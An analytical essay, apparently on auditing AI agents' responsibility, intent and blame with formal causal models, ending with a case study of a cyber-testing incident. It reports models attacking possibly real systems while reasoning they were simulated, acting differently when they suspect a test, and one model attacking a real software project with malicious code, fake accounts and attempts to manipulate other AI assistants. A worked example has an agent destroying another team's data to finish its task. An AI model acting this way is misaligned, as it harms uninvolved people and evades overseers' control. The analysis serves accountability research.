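Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. Its behavior therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission, and an auditor who varied only whether the target was real might have missed this.

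Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that the systems were real led it to acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points it had noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Separate copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence in isolation were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

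Suppose an agent gains 10 by finishing the task and loses *h* if the systems it attacks are real, which it believes with probability *p*. It attacks if *p* is less than 10/*h*. If *h* is 100, a 10% chance that the systems are real is enough to stop it. If *h* is 12, it will carry on until it is about 83% sure. An agent that ignores moderate evidence and stops only when there is no doubt may therefore care little about the harm, or it may care a great deal and be very hard to convince. The auditor cannot tell which from the replay alone, because the auditor controls the evidence and not *p*. Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm, which suggests that *p* did rise, and this is some evidence that it cared little. But its statements are imperfect evidence of its beliefs, since it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

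Moving the replay into a safe simulation adds another difficulty, because the agent may act differently if it recognizes the simulation. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. We therefore can't tell from these results whether they would stop if the systems were real, or would convince themselves that those systems were simulated too.

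Changing one fact can also change whether a model suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that making an act effective or futile influenced how often the Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested, about as much as introducing a goal conflict did. An auditor who means to change only whether an act would work may therefore also change whether the agent thinks anything real is at stake.

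## Measuring the agent's share of responsibility

An auditor who knows what an agent caused and intended still has to decide how much responsibility it bears. The auditor must first establish that the outcome was a harm, and that judgment can change even when the variables and equations stay the same.

### Harm relative to a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give each outcome a utility for the person affected, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. They also choose a default utility, roughly how well off the person could reasonably expect to be. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

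- The outcome has a lower utility than the default.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. "Caused" has the meaning it has in the modified HP definition.

In one of their examples, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the second condition holds. But people don't normally expect free golf clubs. If the default is having none, Robin is no worse off than the default, and Batman has not harmed him. If instead Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his caddy, and Batman has bought him new clubs at the start of every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs, so the same act harms Robin. Similarly, whether an AI support agent harms a customer by refusing a refund depends on whether the company's policy promised one.

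The verdict can also depend on which acts the model includes. In one example, a self-driving car comes up behind a stationary car and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, less severely than hitting the stationary car would have. Beckers and colleagues distinguish harm from strict harm, which also requires that the alternative act would not have left the person worse off. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob objects that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If he could have done so, and the auditor adds "alert Bob" as a third option, the car strictly harmed him.

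*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares the act with a default action instead. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can then never do harm. By that standard, a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction has not harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues object that an act can cause someone to fall below the default utility without intuitively harming them. An auditor has to defend the choice of default under either approach.

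### Counting the changes needed

Once there is a harm, an auditor can grade each agent's responsibility for it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility as

1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent's act alone. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before any one of the remaining six votes would decide the election. Each voter therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1. The modified HP definition also gives 1/6 for the 11–0 victory, because the smallest joint cause contains six votes.

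Now suppose we represent the eleven voters as one bloc, with a single variable. The outcome depends on the bloc's vote without any other change, so the bloc's degree of responsibility is 1. In the same election, each voter had a degree of 1/6 when modeled separately.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives a case in which only the variables' possible values change. One voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. If neither can split their votes, the larger voter is the only cause of the victory and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If they can split them, the smaller voter is also a cause, with a degree of 1/2, because their votes would be decisive if the larger voter split 4–4. The smaller voter's degree would still be 1/2 if they had one vote and the larger voter had 1,000.

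Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests some alternatives. We could use 1/2ᵏ, which falls faster as k grows, or give some variables more weight than others. We could also use the fraction of possible changes that would make the act decisive. Three of the eight possible changes to the larger voter's votes make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 3/8. But this measure depends even more directly on how many values the modeler gives each variable.

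The degree of responsibility also depends on how detailed the model is. Chockler and Halpern calculate that Suzy's throw has a degree of 1/2 in the coarse rock-throwing model, because Billy's throw has to change before hers is decisive. In the fine model, the auditor can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. (If a normality ordering rules out a world where Billy's accurate throw misses, Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2.) When two agents send the same destructive command, a log of which command arrived first can therefore raise one agent's degree from 1/2 to 1 and lower the other's to 0.

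These degrees assume that we know all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame" as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by how probable the agent thought each one was. For example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

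### One agent or three

We can often describe an AI system either as one agent or as several. Suppose a coding system has a planner that proposes commands, a reviewer that checks them and an executor that runs them. If a harmful command gets through only when all three make a mistake, correcting any one mistake would prevent the harm, so each component has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Suppose all three agents have access to a customer's records, and each posts them on a public page. Any one post would have been enough to expose the records. The third agent's post would have been decisive only if the other two had not posted, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/3. The table adds a case in which any two of the three acts are enough. All three agents act in every row.

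| What the harm requires | Degree of the system as one agent | Degree of each of the three agents |
|---|---|---|
| All three acts | 1 | 1 |
| Any two acts | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any one act | 1 | 1/3 |

The degrees add up to 3 in the first row and to 1 in the last, so an auditor who reads them as shares of a fixed total will make mistakes. If ten agents had each posted the records, each would have a degree of only 1/10, although the customer would be no better off.

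One way to avoid this is to look for a common cause. If the planner, reviewer and executor are copies of one language model, and a flaw in it led to all three posts, the auditor can add a variable for the flaw. Fixing the flaw would have prevented all three posts, so the flaw has a degree of 1, although each post still has a degree of 1/3. If three vendors built the agents and each failed for a different reason, there may be no such variable, and the auditor has more reason to treat them as three agents.

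### How much the act raised the risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness differently, by asking how much the agent could have reduced the probability of the harm, and at what cost. Let Pr(φ | a) be the probability of the harm φ if the agent does a, and let c(a) be the expected cost of doing a. For an alternative act a′, let

δ = max(0, Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a′)).

The degree of blameworthiness of a compared with a′ is then

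δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

N is a number greater than the cost of any available act, and a larger N makes costs matter less. The agent's overall degree is the highest it gets when we compare its act with each alternative.

For example, an agent updates a database without a backup, at a 30% risk of losing data. A backup would have reduced the risk to 5%, so δ is 0.25. If the backup costs 2 more and N is 10, the degree is 0.25 × 8/10 = 0.2. If N is 4, the degree is 0.25 × 2/4 = 0.125. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary from case to case and accept that the weight given to costs is somewhat subjective.

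The degree always applies to a particular outcome. Suppose six people will die if no one acts, and pulling a lever won't help five of them but will reduce the sixth person's risk of death to 20%. If we ignore costs, an agent that does nothing has a degree of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

The auditor also has to decide whose probabilities to use. Suppose someone drives home after several beers, believing that an accident is unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian. Or suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warning about heart conditions, and a patient with a heart condition dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't want the driver's confidence or the doctor's ignorance to reduce the blame, so they let the auditor use the probabilities that the person should have had. Similarly, if an AI agent never opened the documentation and thought the risk was 1% when the documentation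 said 40%, and a free alternative had no risk, its degree of blame is 0.01 with its own probabilities and 0.4 with the ones it should have had. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used what the person believed beforehand, what they should have believed, and what they believed afterwards.

**The choice of cost variables** also depends partly on the modeler. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention effort, time, emotional strain and danger. We don't usually blame Bob for failing to save Tom if he would have had to give up his own life. But because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure costs with the agent's own utilities, an agent that cares too much about finishing quickly gets less blame. If the agent in the database example assigns the delay a cost of 9 rather than 2, its degree of blameworthiness falls from 0.2 to 0.025. An auditor who replaces a careless agent's probabilities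 should therefore consider replacing an obsessive agent's costs too, for instance with costs based on the delay its operator would have accepted.

The last choice is **which alternatives** to count as available. Adding an alternative to the reference set could remove a finding of intent in the intent test, but it can never make the agent less blameworthy here, because the formula uses the highest degree from any comparison. Suppose the agent could also have asked its operator for help, which would have reduced the risk to 1% at an extra cost of 3. Its degree rises slightly, from 0.2 to 0.29 × 7/10 = 0.203. A vendor defending its agent therefore has a reason to keep the list of alternatives short, and the auditor should check it against the agent's actual tools and permissions.

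### When no single agent makes a difference

In a large group, this formula can assign almost no blame. In a numerical version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's overfishing example, suppose that all ten fishermen in a fleet overfish, the stocks can survive if no more than two do, and each fisherman is 99% sure that at least three of the others will. By his own estimate, his restraint has at most a 1% chance of making a difference, so his degree of blameworthiness is at most 0.01. The total for all ten fishermen is at most 0.1.

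If we treat the fishermen as a single agent, that agent could have saved the stocks, and its degree of blame is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it disconcerting that each individual can get much less than an equal share of that blame. They suggest that degrees of responsibility might help to divide it, but leave open how to combine the two measures. With my numbers, each fisherman's degree of responsibility is 1/8, because seven others would have to hold back before his catch became decisive.

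An operator may run thousands of copies of an agent that together overload a server, even though each copy correctly predicts that its own requests will make no difference. If the copies follow the same instructions, it makes sense to treat them as one agent, because changing the instructions would change what all of them do.

### Responsible without making a difference

Beckers (2023) offers a rival account in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it controlled its act, the act caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. For current AI systems, Beckers treats any act that results from the program running correctly as under the system's control.

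The account builds on work by Braham and van Hees, who hold agents responsible for outcomes they caused if they failed to minimize the probability of causing them. In one of their examples, two assassins shoot a victim simultaneously, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither assassin could have prevented the death, but both seem clearly responsible. If each was certain that the other would shoot, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives both a degree of blameworthiness of 0, because holding fire would not have made the death less likely.

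Beckers combines the two approaches by requiring an agent to minimize first the probability of the outcome and then, if it can, the probability of causing it. Neither assassin would have changed the victim's chances by holding fire, but each would have avoided being a cause, so both are responsible. The probability of the outcome comes first because an agent shouldn't avoid causing a harm by choosing an act that makes the harm more likely.

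Suppose two AI agents leak the same file, each certain that the other will leak it too. Either leak would be enough, and keeping the file private would cost them nothing. The three accounts give these results:

| Account | Each agent separately | Both as one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 0 | 1 |
| Beckers | Responsible | Responsible |

In this case, Beckers's verdict does not depend on how we group the agents. It still depends on the other variables, because the agent's act must be a cause of the outcome. In the coarse rock-throwing model, nothing distinguishes the two throws, so if Suzy and Billy had the same beliefs and Suzy is responsible under this account, Billy must be too.

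Beckers also treats responsibility as weaker than blame. Blame further depends on how bad the outcome was, whether it prevented something worse, and how burdensome the alternatives would have been. An auditor who finds an agent responsible in this sense still has to make most of the choices that the blameworthiness formula requires before blaming the agent.

### Adding a list of duties

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an auditing system that separates causal involvement from breach of duty. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states what effect each message should have. After an incident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then uses the modified HP definition to find and grade the causes, and reruns the incident to check each one. Audita treats an agent as culpable only if the agent was a cause and also broke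 a duty registered for it.

In one simulated accident, a sensor detects a person entering a robot's work area. A supervising agent has a duty to stop the robot but does nothing, and the robot carries on under an earlier command. The command and the missing stop signal each have a degree of 1, since changing either would have prevented the accident. But only the supervisor is culpable, because it alone broke a duty. An agent can also break a duty without being a cause, for instance if it skips a required review but a safety lock blocks its command.

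Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language models that solved school math problems together, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier. They measured each method's error by adding up the differences between the degrees it reported and the correct ones:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model asked to name the culprit | 0.589 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
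| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over possible groups | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties but not the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so naming only one of them would have been incomplete. Audita made no errors on simulated robot accidents. In 300 accidents that no agent had caused, it held no agent responsible, while the language models always named one, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

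These results show that Audita applies its definitions reliably, but they are weaker evidence that the definitions are right. Du and Chen calculated the correct degrees of responsibility with the same measure that Audita uses and counted only agents that had broken a duty, so a version of Audita without duties was bound to do worse. The robot accidents were also simulated, though public accident reports inspired most of their structures.

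Registering duties in advance protects agents from some unfair verdicts. In 600 simulated incidents, an attacker arranged events so that a rule-following agent really was a cause of the harm, with a degree of 1, but Audita never found that agent culpable. Registration also prevents either side from changing the duties after an incident to get the verdict it wants.

But the modeler also chooses the duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard for a breach, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. The duties also determine some of the variables, because Audita includes a variable for a missing message only if an agent had a duty to send it. If nobody had registered the supervisor's duty to stop the robot, the model would have no variable for the missing stop signal, so the supervisor's silence could not count as a cause.

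A longer list of duties cannot solve every problem either, because an agent may follow all its rules, reason carefully and still give a wrong answer that causes harm. Du and Chen prove that where such errors are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. They choose to clear the agents, as negligence law would.

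Audita's degrees of responsibility also depend on how the record divides an agent's output. Du and Chen want an agent to get the same degree whether it sends one message or splits it into three. They prove this for messages that produce their effect only together, but not for messages that are each sufficient alone. By their formula, an agent that sends one harmful message has a degree of 1. If it sends two, either of which would have caused the harm, the smallest joint cause contains both messages and the agent's degree falls to 1/2. An auditor can prevent this by merging an agent's redundant messages into a single variable before calculating its degree.

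## A worked audit with numbers

Suppose an AI agent is working on a shared server and runs out of memory because another team's job is using most of it. The agent can stop the job, which frees the memory at once but destroys the job's unsaved data. It can ask the other team to free some memory, which would work but take half an hour. Or it can do nothing, in which case its own task fails. The agent stops the job, and the other team loses its data.

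### The model and its numbers

The variable A stands for the agent's act and has the values "stop", "ask" and "nothing". The other variables are either 0 or 1:

- K is 1 if the job stops, which happens if A = stop.
- L is 1 if the team loses its data, and L = K.
- M is 1 if the memory becomes free at once, and M = K.
- T is 1 if the agent finishes its task, which happens if M = 1 or A = ask.
- Y is 1 if there is a delay, which happens if A = ask and M = 0.

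The agent's utility is 10T − 2L − 3Y, minus 0.1 for effort if it stops the job. Stopping the job gives 10 − 2 − 0.1 = 7.9, asking gives 10 − 3 = 7, and doing nothing gives 0.

In a real audit these numbers would be estimates, but the agent's choice limits what they can be. If the other team's loss had counted for 3 instead of 2, stopping the job would have given only 6.9, and the agent would have asked. Given the other numbers, the loss can't have counted for more than 2.9.

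### Did the agent intend the loss?

For the counterfactual intent test, we hold each outcome at the value that stopping the job produced and calculate what the agent would have got from another act.

| Held fixed | Utility of doing nothing | Utility of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7 |
| The job stops | 8 | 8 |
| The team loses its data | −2 | 5 |
| The memory is free at once | 10 | 10 |
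| The agent finishes its task | 10 | 7 |
| There is no delay | 0 | 10 |

An outcome is sufficient by itself if the number is at least 7.9. If the job were going to stop anyway, the memory would be freed and the data would disappear, so either alternative would give 10 − 2 = 8. The job stopping is therefore sufficient. If only the data were going to disappear, the job would still be using the memory. Doing nothing would then give −2 and asking would give 10 − 2 − 3 = 5, so the data disappearing is not sufficient.

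The agent therefore intended the job to stop and the memory to become free, but it did not intend the loss. This verdict also requires checking whether the loss belongs to a larger minimal set. When the alternative is doing nothing, the only other outcome that isn't sufficient by itself is the absence of a delay, and holding both it and the loss fixed still gives −2. When the alternative is asking, the only other such outcome is finishing the task, and holding both it and the loss fixed gives 5.

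Suppose we merge K and L into one variable, D, for "the job stops and the team loses its data", with M = D. If we hold D fixed, we get 8 under either alternative, so the agent intended the merged event, which includes the loss.

The size of the loss doesn't affect either verdict. If the loss counts for ℓ, stopping the job gives 9.9 − ℓ. With separate variables, holding the loss fixed gives −ℓ for doing nothing and 7 − ℓ for asking, both less than 9.9 − ℓ. The test can still detect malice. Suppose the agent instead gained 5 from the other team's loss, so that stopping the job gave 14.9. Doing nothing would give 10 with the agent's task held fixed, 5 with the loss held fixed and 15 with both held fixed. The agent would then have intended the loss even with separate variables.

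Which model is better depends on the agent and the server. If the server had a command that saves a job's data before stopping it, and the agent knew about this command, the agent could distinguish between stopping the job and losing the data. The auditor should then use a separate variable for each.

### Finishing the task or avoiding a delay

The two columns of the table show different motives for the agent. Compared with doing nothing, the agent intended to finish its task and did not intend to avoid a delay. Asking would also have got the task done, so compared with asking, the agent intended only to avoid the delay.

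If the reference set contains both alternatives, we take the higher number in each row. Finishing the task and avoiding a delay then both reach 10, so the agent intended both. The highest number for the loss is 5, so the agent still did not intend it.

The auditor doesn't have to decide which comparison is correct, because comparing the action with doing nothing explains why the agent acted at all, and comparing it with asking explains why the agent didn't ask. If the agent's instructions required it to ask, the other team will mainly want to know why it didn't.

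### A restart that would have destroyed the data anyway

The agent stopped the job at 2 p.m. Suppose an administrator restarted the server at 6 p.m., which would have wiped the job's data if the agent had left the job running. The agent knew nothing about the restart.

Let R be 1 if the administrator restarts the server. With one variable for the loss, the equation is

L = max(K, R)

and all three variables equal 1. This is the coarse rock-throwing model again, with the agent as Suzy and the restart as Billy. Under the modified HP definition, the stop and the restart are therefore jointly a cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

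As in the fine rock-throwing model, we can add a variable for each route to the loss. S is 1 if stopping the job destroys the data, and W is 1 if the restart does:

S = K

W = min(R, 1 − S)

L = max(S, W).

W is 0 because there was nothing left for the restart to destroy. With W held at 0, stopping the job is a cause by itself, with a degree of responsibility of 1, and the restart is not part of a cause.

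The server log supports the second model if it shows that the data disappeared at 2 p.m. By Caltais and colleagues' standard for intermediate variables, the auditor should also be able to say how the restart could have spared the data, for example if the administrator had first copied all running jobs to another machine.

Dating the loss does not give the same result. If L₂ stands for "the data are missing at 2 p.m." and L₆ for "the data are missing at 6 p.m.", the equations are L₂ = K and L₆ = max(L₂, R). Stopping the job passes the but-for test for L₂, but for L₆ it is still only a joint cause with the restart. However, the dated model includes a harm that the other models leave out. The team was without its data for four hours before the restart, which may be the harm that matters if the team had a deadline at 4 p.m.

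The restart doesn't change the verdicts on intent, because the agent's subjective model had no variable for it.

### How much blame?

The agent was certain that the team would lose its data if the agent stopped the job and would keep it otherwise. Given those beliefs, stopping the job raised the chance of loss from 0 to 1. For someone who knew about the restart, the chance of loss was 1 whatever the agent did, so the increase and the blame are both 0.

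Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this zero in an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Jones caused the death and intended it, but if Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0. They find this reasonable, partly because such certainty is rare in practice. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. We might think the army would very likely succeed, but we could hardly be certain, so the voter still bears some blame.

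The agent is like a Jones who has never heard of Black, so using its own beliefs doesn't reduce the blame. It's less clear what to do if the restart was on a maintenance calendar that the agent should have read. When a doctor fails to read a drug's warning, using the beliefs the doctor should have had increases the blame. Here, using the beliefs the agent should have had would reduce the blame, so the agent would benefit from a fact it had carelessly overlooked. An auditor could reasonably report both figures.

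To include costs, let N be 20 and suppose first that only delay counts as a cost. Doing nothing involves no delay, so the comparison with doing nothing gives 1 × 20/20 = 1. Asking has a cost of 3, which gives 1 × 17/20 = 0.85. The definition uses the highest figure, so the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 1.

Now suppose an unfinished task also costs 10, and we include the 0.1 for stopping the job. Doing nothing costs 9.9 more than stopping the job, which gives (20 − 9.9)/20 = 0.505. Asking costs 2.9 more, which gives (20 − 2.9)/20 = 0.855. The degree of blameworthiness is now 0.855.

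The two figures are close because the agent had a low-cost alternative. If nobody on the other team could have answered, the agent's only alternative would have been to do nothing, and the choice of cost variables would have moved the result from 1 to 0.505. The result also depends on N. If an unfinished task counts as a cost, the degree is about 0.74 when N is 11 and 0.97 when N is 100.

### All the verdicts together

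| Question | Modeling choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent intend the loss? | Stopping and loss separate | No |
| Did the agent intend the loss? | Stopping and loss merged | Yes |
| Did it intend to finish its task? | Compared with doing nothing | Yes |
| Did it intend to finish its task? | Compared with asking | No |
| Did it intend to avoid a delay? | Compared with doing nothing | No |
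| Did it intend to avoid a delay? | Compared with asking | Yes |
| Did stopping the job cause the loss? | One variable for the loss | Only jointly with the restart |
| Did stopping the job cause the loss? | A variable for each route | Yes, by itself |
| How blameworthy was it (N = 20)? | Its own beliefs, only delay is a cost | 1 |
| How blameworthy was it (N = 20)? | Its own beliefs, an unfinished task is also a cost | 0.855 |
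| How blameworthy was it (N = 20)? | Beliefs of someone who knew of the restart | 0 |

The company that sold the agent and the other team's lawyer could each choose the rows they like and report conflicting verdicts without making an arithmetical mistake. The company could report that the agent did not intend the loss, was only part of its cause and deserves no blame, while the lawyer could report that the agent intended the loss, caused it alone and deserves full blame.

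### Reporting a verdict that depends on the model

The auditor should write down the variables, their values, the reference set and the cost variables before calculating any verdicts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how categories can produce a result. They asked how malicious instructions reached agents that then did something unsafe. In 84.9% of successful attacks, the instructions arrived in a response from an online service. But services also carried the instructions in 84.6% of the test tasks they had labeled, so the figure mostly reflected the makeup of the test. Before calculating any outcomes, they had decided not to rank the channels if fewer than three categories remained. Only two remained, so they drew no conclusion about which channel was more dangerous.

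An auditor will sometimes need to add a variable later, for instance after finding the restart in a log. That is fine if the report gives the date of the change, the reason for it, and the verdict before and after.

**An auditor should name every model tried and give each one's verdict separately.** Social scientists have a similar problem when a result depends on how they analyze the data. One response is multiverse analysis, which repeats the analysis under many combinations of choices. Critics often do this only after a study is published, so *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) recommends that researchers do it for their own studies, preferably following a preregistered plan. Likewise, an auditor should try the models that the vendor and the other team are likely to propose before they propose them.

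But pooling the results can be misleading. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) argues for stating rival causal assumptions as separate graphs and reporting the results under each. One application estimates how much more union members earn than other workers. Researchers disagree about whether occupation affects union membership or membership affects occupation, and the answer determines whether to adjust for occupation. When Okubo pooled all the analyses, one in five gave a negative estimate, and the result failed the usual standard of robustness. Yet the estimate was positive and statistically significant under each of the six graphs that allowed one. A seventh graph allowed no estimate from the available data, but Okubo kept it on the list.

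Reporting that the agent intended the loss "in one model out of three" would therefore be a mistake, because the fraction depends on how many versions of each model the auditor happened to write down.

The auditor should also exclude models that nobody can defend. In another of Okubo's applications, estimates of the effect of a job training program ranged from about −$8,500 to +$1,700. The changes of sign came from analyses that ignored people's earnings before the program, and Okubo found no causal account that justified leaving those earnings out. In our case, once the log shows when the data disappeared, the auditor has a similar reason to reject the model with a single variable for the loss.

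In every model, the agent intended to stop the job and free the memory, and stopping the job was at least part of the cause of the loss. If we use the agent's own beliefs and N = 20, its degree of blameworthiness is at least 0.855 in every model.

**For each remaining disagreement, name the replay or record that would settle it.** If there is none, the auditor should say so.

### What the log has to contain

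In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) require an agent's records to show what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it complied with a stated policy and who was responsible. The auditor must also be able to trust that nobody has altered the records. In this framework, a policy check can result in "comply", "violate" or "undecidable".

Suppose a policy lets an agent stop another team's job only with that team's approval. The log has to record who owned the job and whether the owner approved. If it contains only the command and the time, the auditor can't decide whether the agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that a single missing field can make a policy undecidable, however many events the log contains.

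The log should also include failed attempts and retries. An agent that asked the other team, was refused, and stopped the job anyway is in a different position from one that never asked. The log should also let readers trace responsibility from the command back to whoever started the task, because otherwise it may record only the tool that stopped the job.

Nian and colleagues recommend digital signatures, with each log entry linked to the one before so that later changes can be detected. Signing a log after the incident can't prove that nobody changed it earlier. This kind of logging seems practical, since a tool that checked and recorded each command before running it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But all their evidence comes from tools they developed, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

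An auditor also needs evidence of what the agent believed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, distinguish problems in an agent's circumstances, such as information it couldn't access, from errors in how it understood or used the information it had. The agent's ignorance of the restart was a problem in its circumstances if the maintenance calendar was unavailable, but an error in understanding if it opened the calendar and misread the date. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack the agent's written reasoning, which could help an auditor tell these apart.

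The calendar may also have changed since the agent acted, so an auditor who checks it a week later may find a notice that somebody added afterward. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends saving as much as possible of the text the agent had in front of it, and the source of each piece, because some of it may not exist after the incident.

### Which replays would settle the rest?

The auditor can replay the agent's run with one thing changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes several possible changes, including replacing a tool's output, editing the agent's earlier context and forcing a different action. Shah runs each version repeatedly and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

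The auditor first has to find the right step to change. In Shah's example, a customer support agent issues a refund it shouldn't have, but it decided to do so one step earlier. Shah's method is to have the agent decide again at each step and look for the last step where this still clearly changes the outcome. In our case, the agent may have committed to stopping the job when it wrote its plan, several steps before it sent the command.

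Four of the open questions would need different evidence:

- **Could the agent separate stopping the job from losing the data?** The auditor can add a command that saves a job's data before stopping it. For an agent with our utilities and separate variables, this would be worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, compared with 7.9 for the ordinary command. An agent that still uses the ordinary command may not distinguish the two outcomes, or may not care about the loss. But the new command could itself teach the agent the difference, so the auditor should first check whether its original reasoning mentioned the data.
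- **Was it trying to avoid a delay?** Suppose the cost of waiting is proportional to time, so that 30 minutes costs 3. Asking is then better than stopping the job if the wait is under 21 minutes. The auditor can have the other team promise an answer within five minutes. If the agent stops the job anyway, the estimated utilities are wrong.
- **Did it know about the restart?** A replay of the agent's choice can't answer this. If the agent knew, asking would give 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 and doing nothing would give −2, so it would have even more reason to stop the job. The auditor has to rely on the log.
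- **Would the restart really have destroyed the data?** The auditor can leave the job running on a copy of the server and restart it. If the data survive, stopping the job passes the but-for test, and the auditor no longer needs a separate variable for each route.

All of this should happen on copies, with a substitute for the other team's job. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and has tested the method only on artificial examples with known answers.

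Even an exact copy of the files may not reproduce the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the random number sequence. Once they restored that too, all 24 matched the original. They used a fixed script rather than a language model, so we don't know how much such differences would affect an agent's decisions. An auditor should still replay the incident with nothing changed and compare the result with the original log, because comparing the replays only with each other would not have revealed the problem.

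### Does this make audits arbitrary?

The vendor and the lawyer can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, but most of the modeling choices in the stopped-job case are easy to criticize. An audit could prove whatever the auditor wanted if the auditor could choose a model, keep the others secret and never have to defend the choice.

The vendor's verdict of no blame relies on the restart, which the agent didn't know about. Unless the agent should have known, the vendor is judging the decision with hindsight. The vendor's claim that the agent was only part of the cause relies on a model that leaves out when the data disappeared. The lawyer's finding of intent relies on merging the stop and the data loss into one variable. If the server has a command that saves the data first, the lawyer's model can't represent what that command would do, which is the kind of objection Halpern and Hitchcock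 consider legitimate. The lawyer could reply that the agent's own model was equally crude, but would then need evidence about the agent, such as evidence that it had never come across the command.

If the log and the replays turn out this way, the remaining verdict is that the agent caused the loss by itself and did not intend it. Judged by the agent's own beliefs, its degree of blameworthiness is between 0.855 and 1 with N = 20. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far the cost of asking, or of leaving the task unfinished, should excuse the agent. Replays can't settle that question because it is about values, but the auditor can show how different answers change the result.

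In other cases, there won't be enough evidence to choose between two defensible models that give different verdicts about intent. How much this matters depends on how the verdict will be used. In every model, stopping the job was at least part of the cause of the data loss, which is enough for the company to require its agents to save other teams' data before stopping their jobs. But the company should tell the other team that the agent meant to destroy its data only if every model it can't rule out supports that verdict.

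## Applying the steps to a model's attack on a software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested several AI models on a hacking exercise. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went onto the open internet and attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It proposed a change that contained malicious code, and used several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer rejected the change. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

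Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* reports a total of 10 such runs out of 122 across all the models.

### Did the attack cause a harm?

Mythos 5's responsibility depends on which outcome the auditor calls the harm. If the harm is a compromised software project, the maintainer's refusal prevented it, so Mythos 5's degree of responsibility for it is 0. If the harm is that a real person had to deal with an organized deception, it did occur, and it would not have occurred without the attack. The definition by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also requires a default. Here the default could be that a maintainer can expect not to be a target in someone else's hacking exercise, which seems easy to defend.

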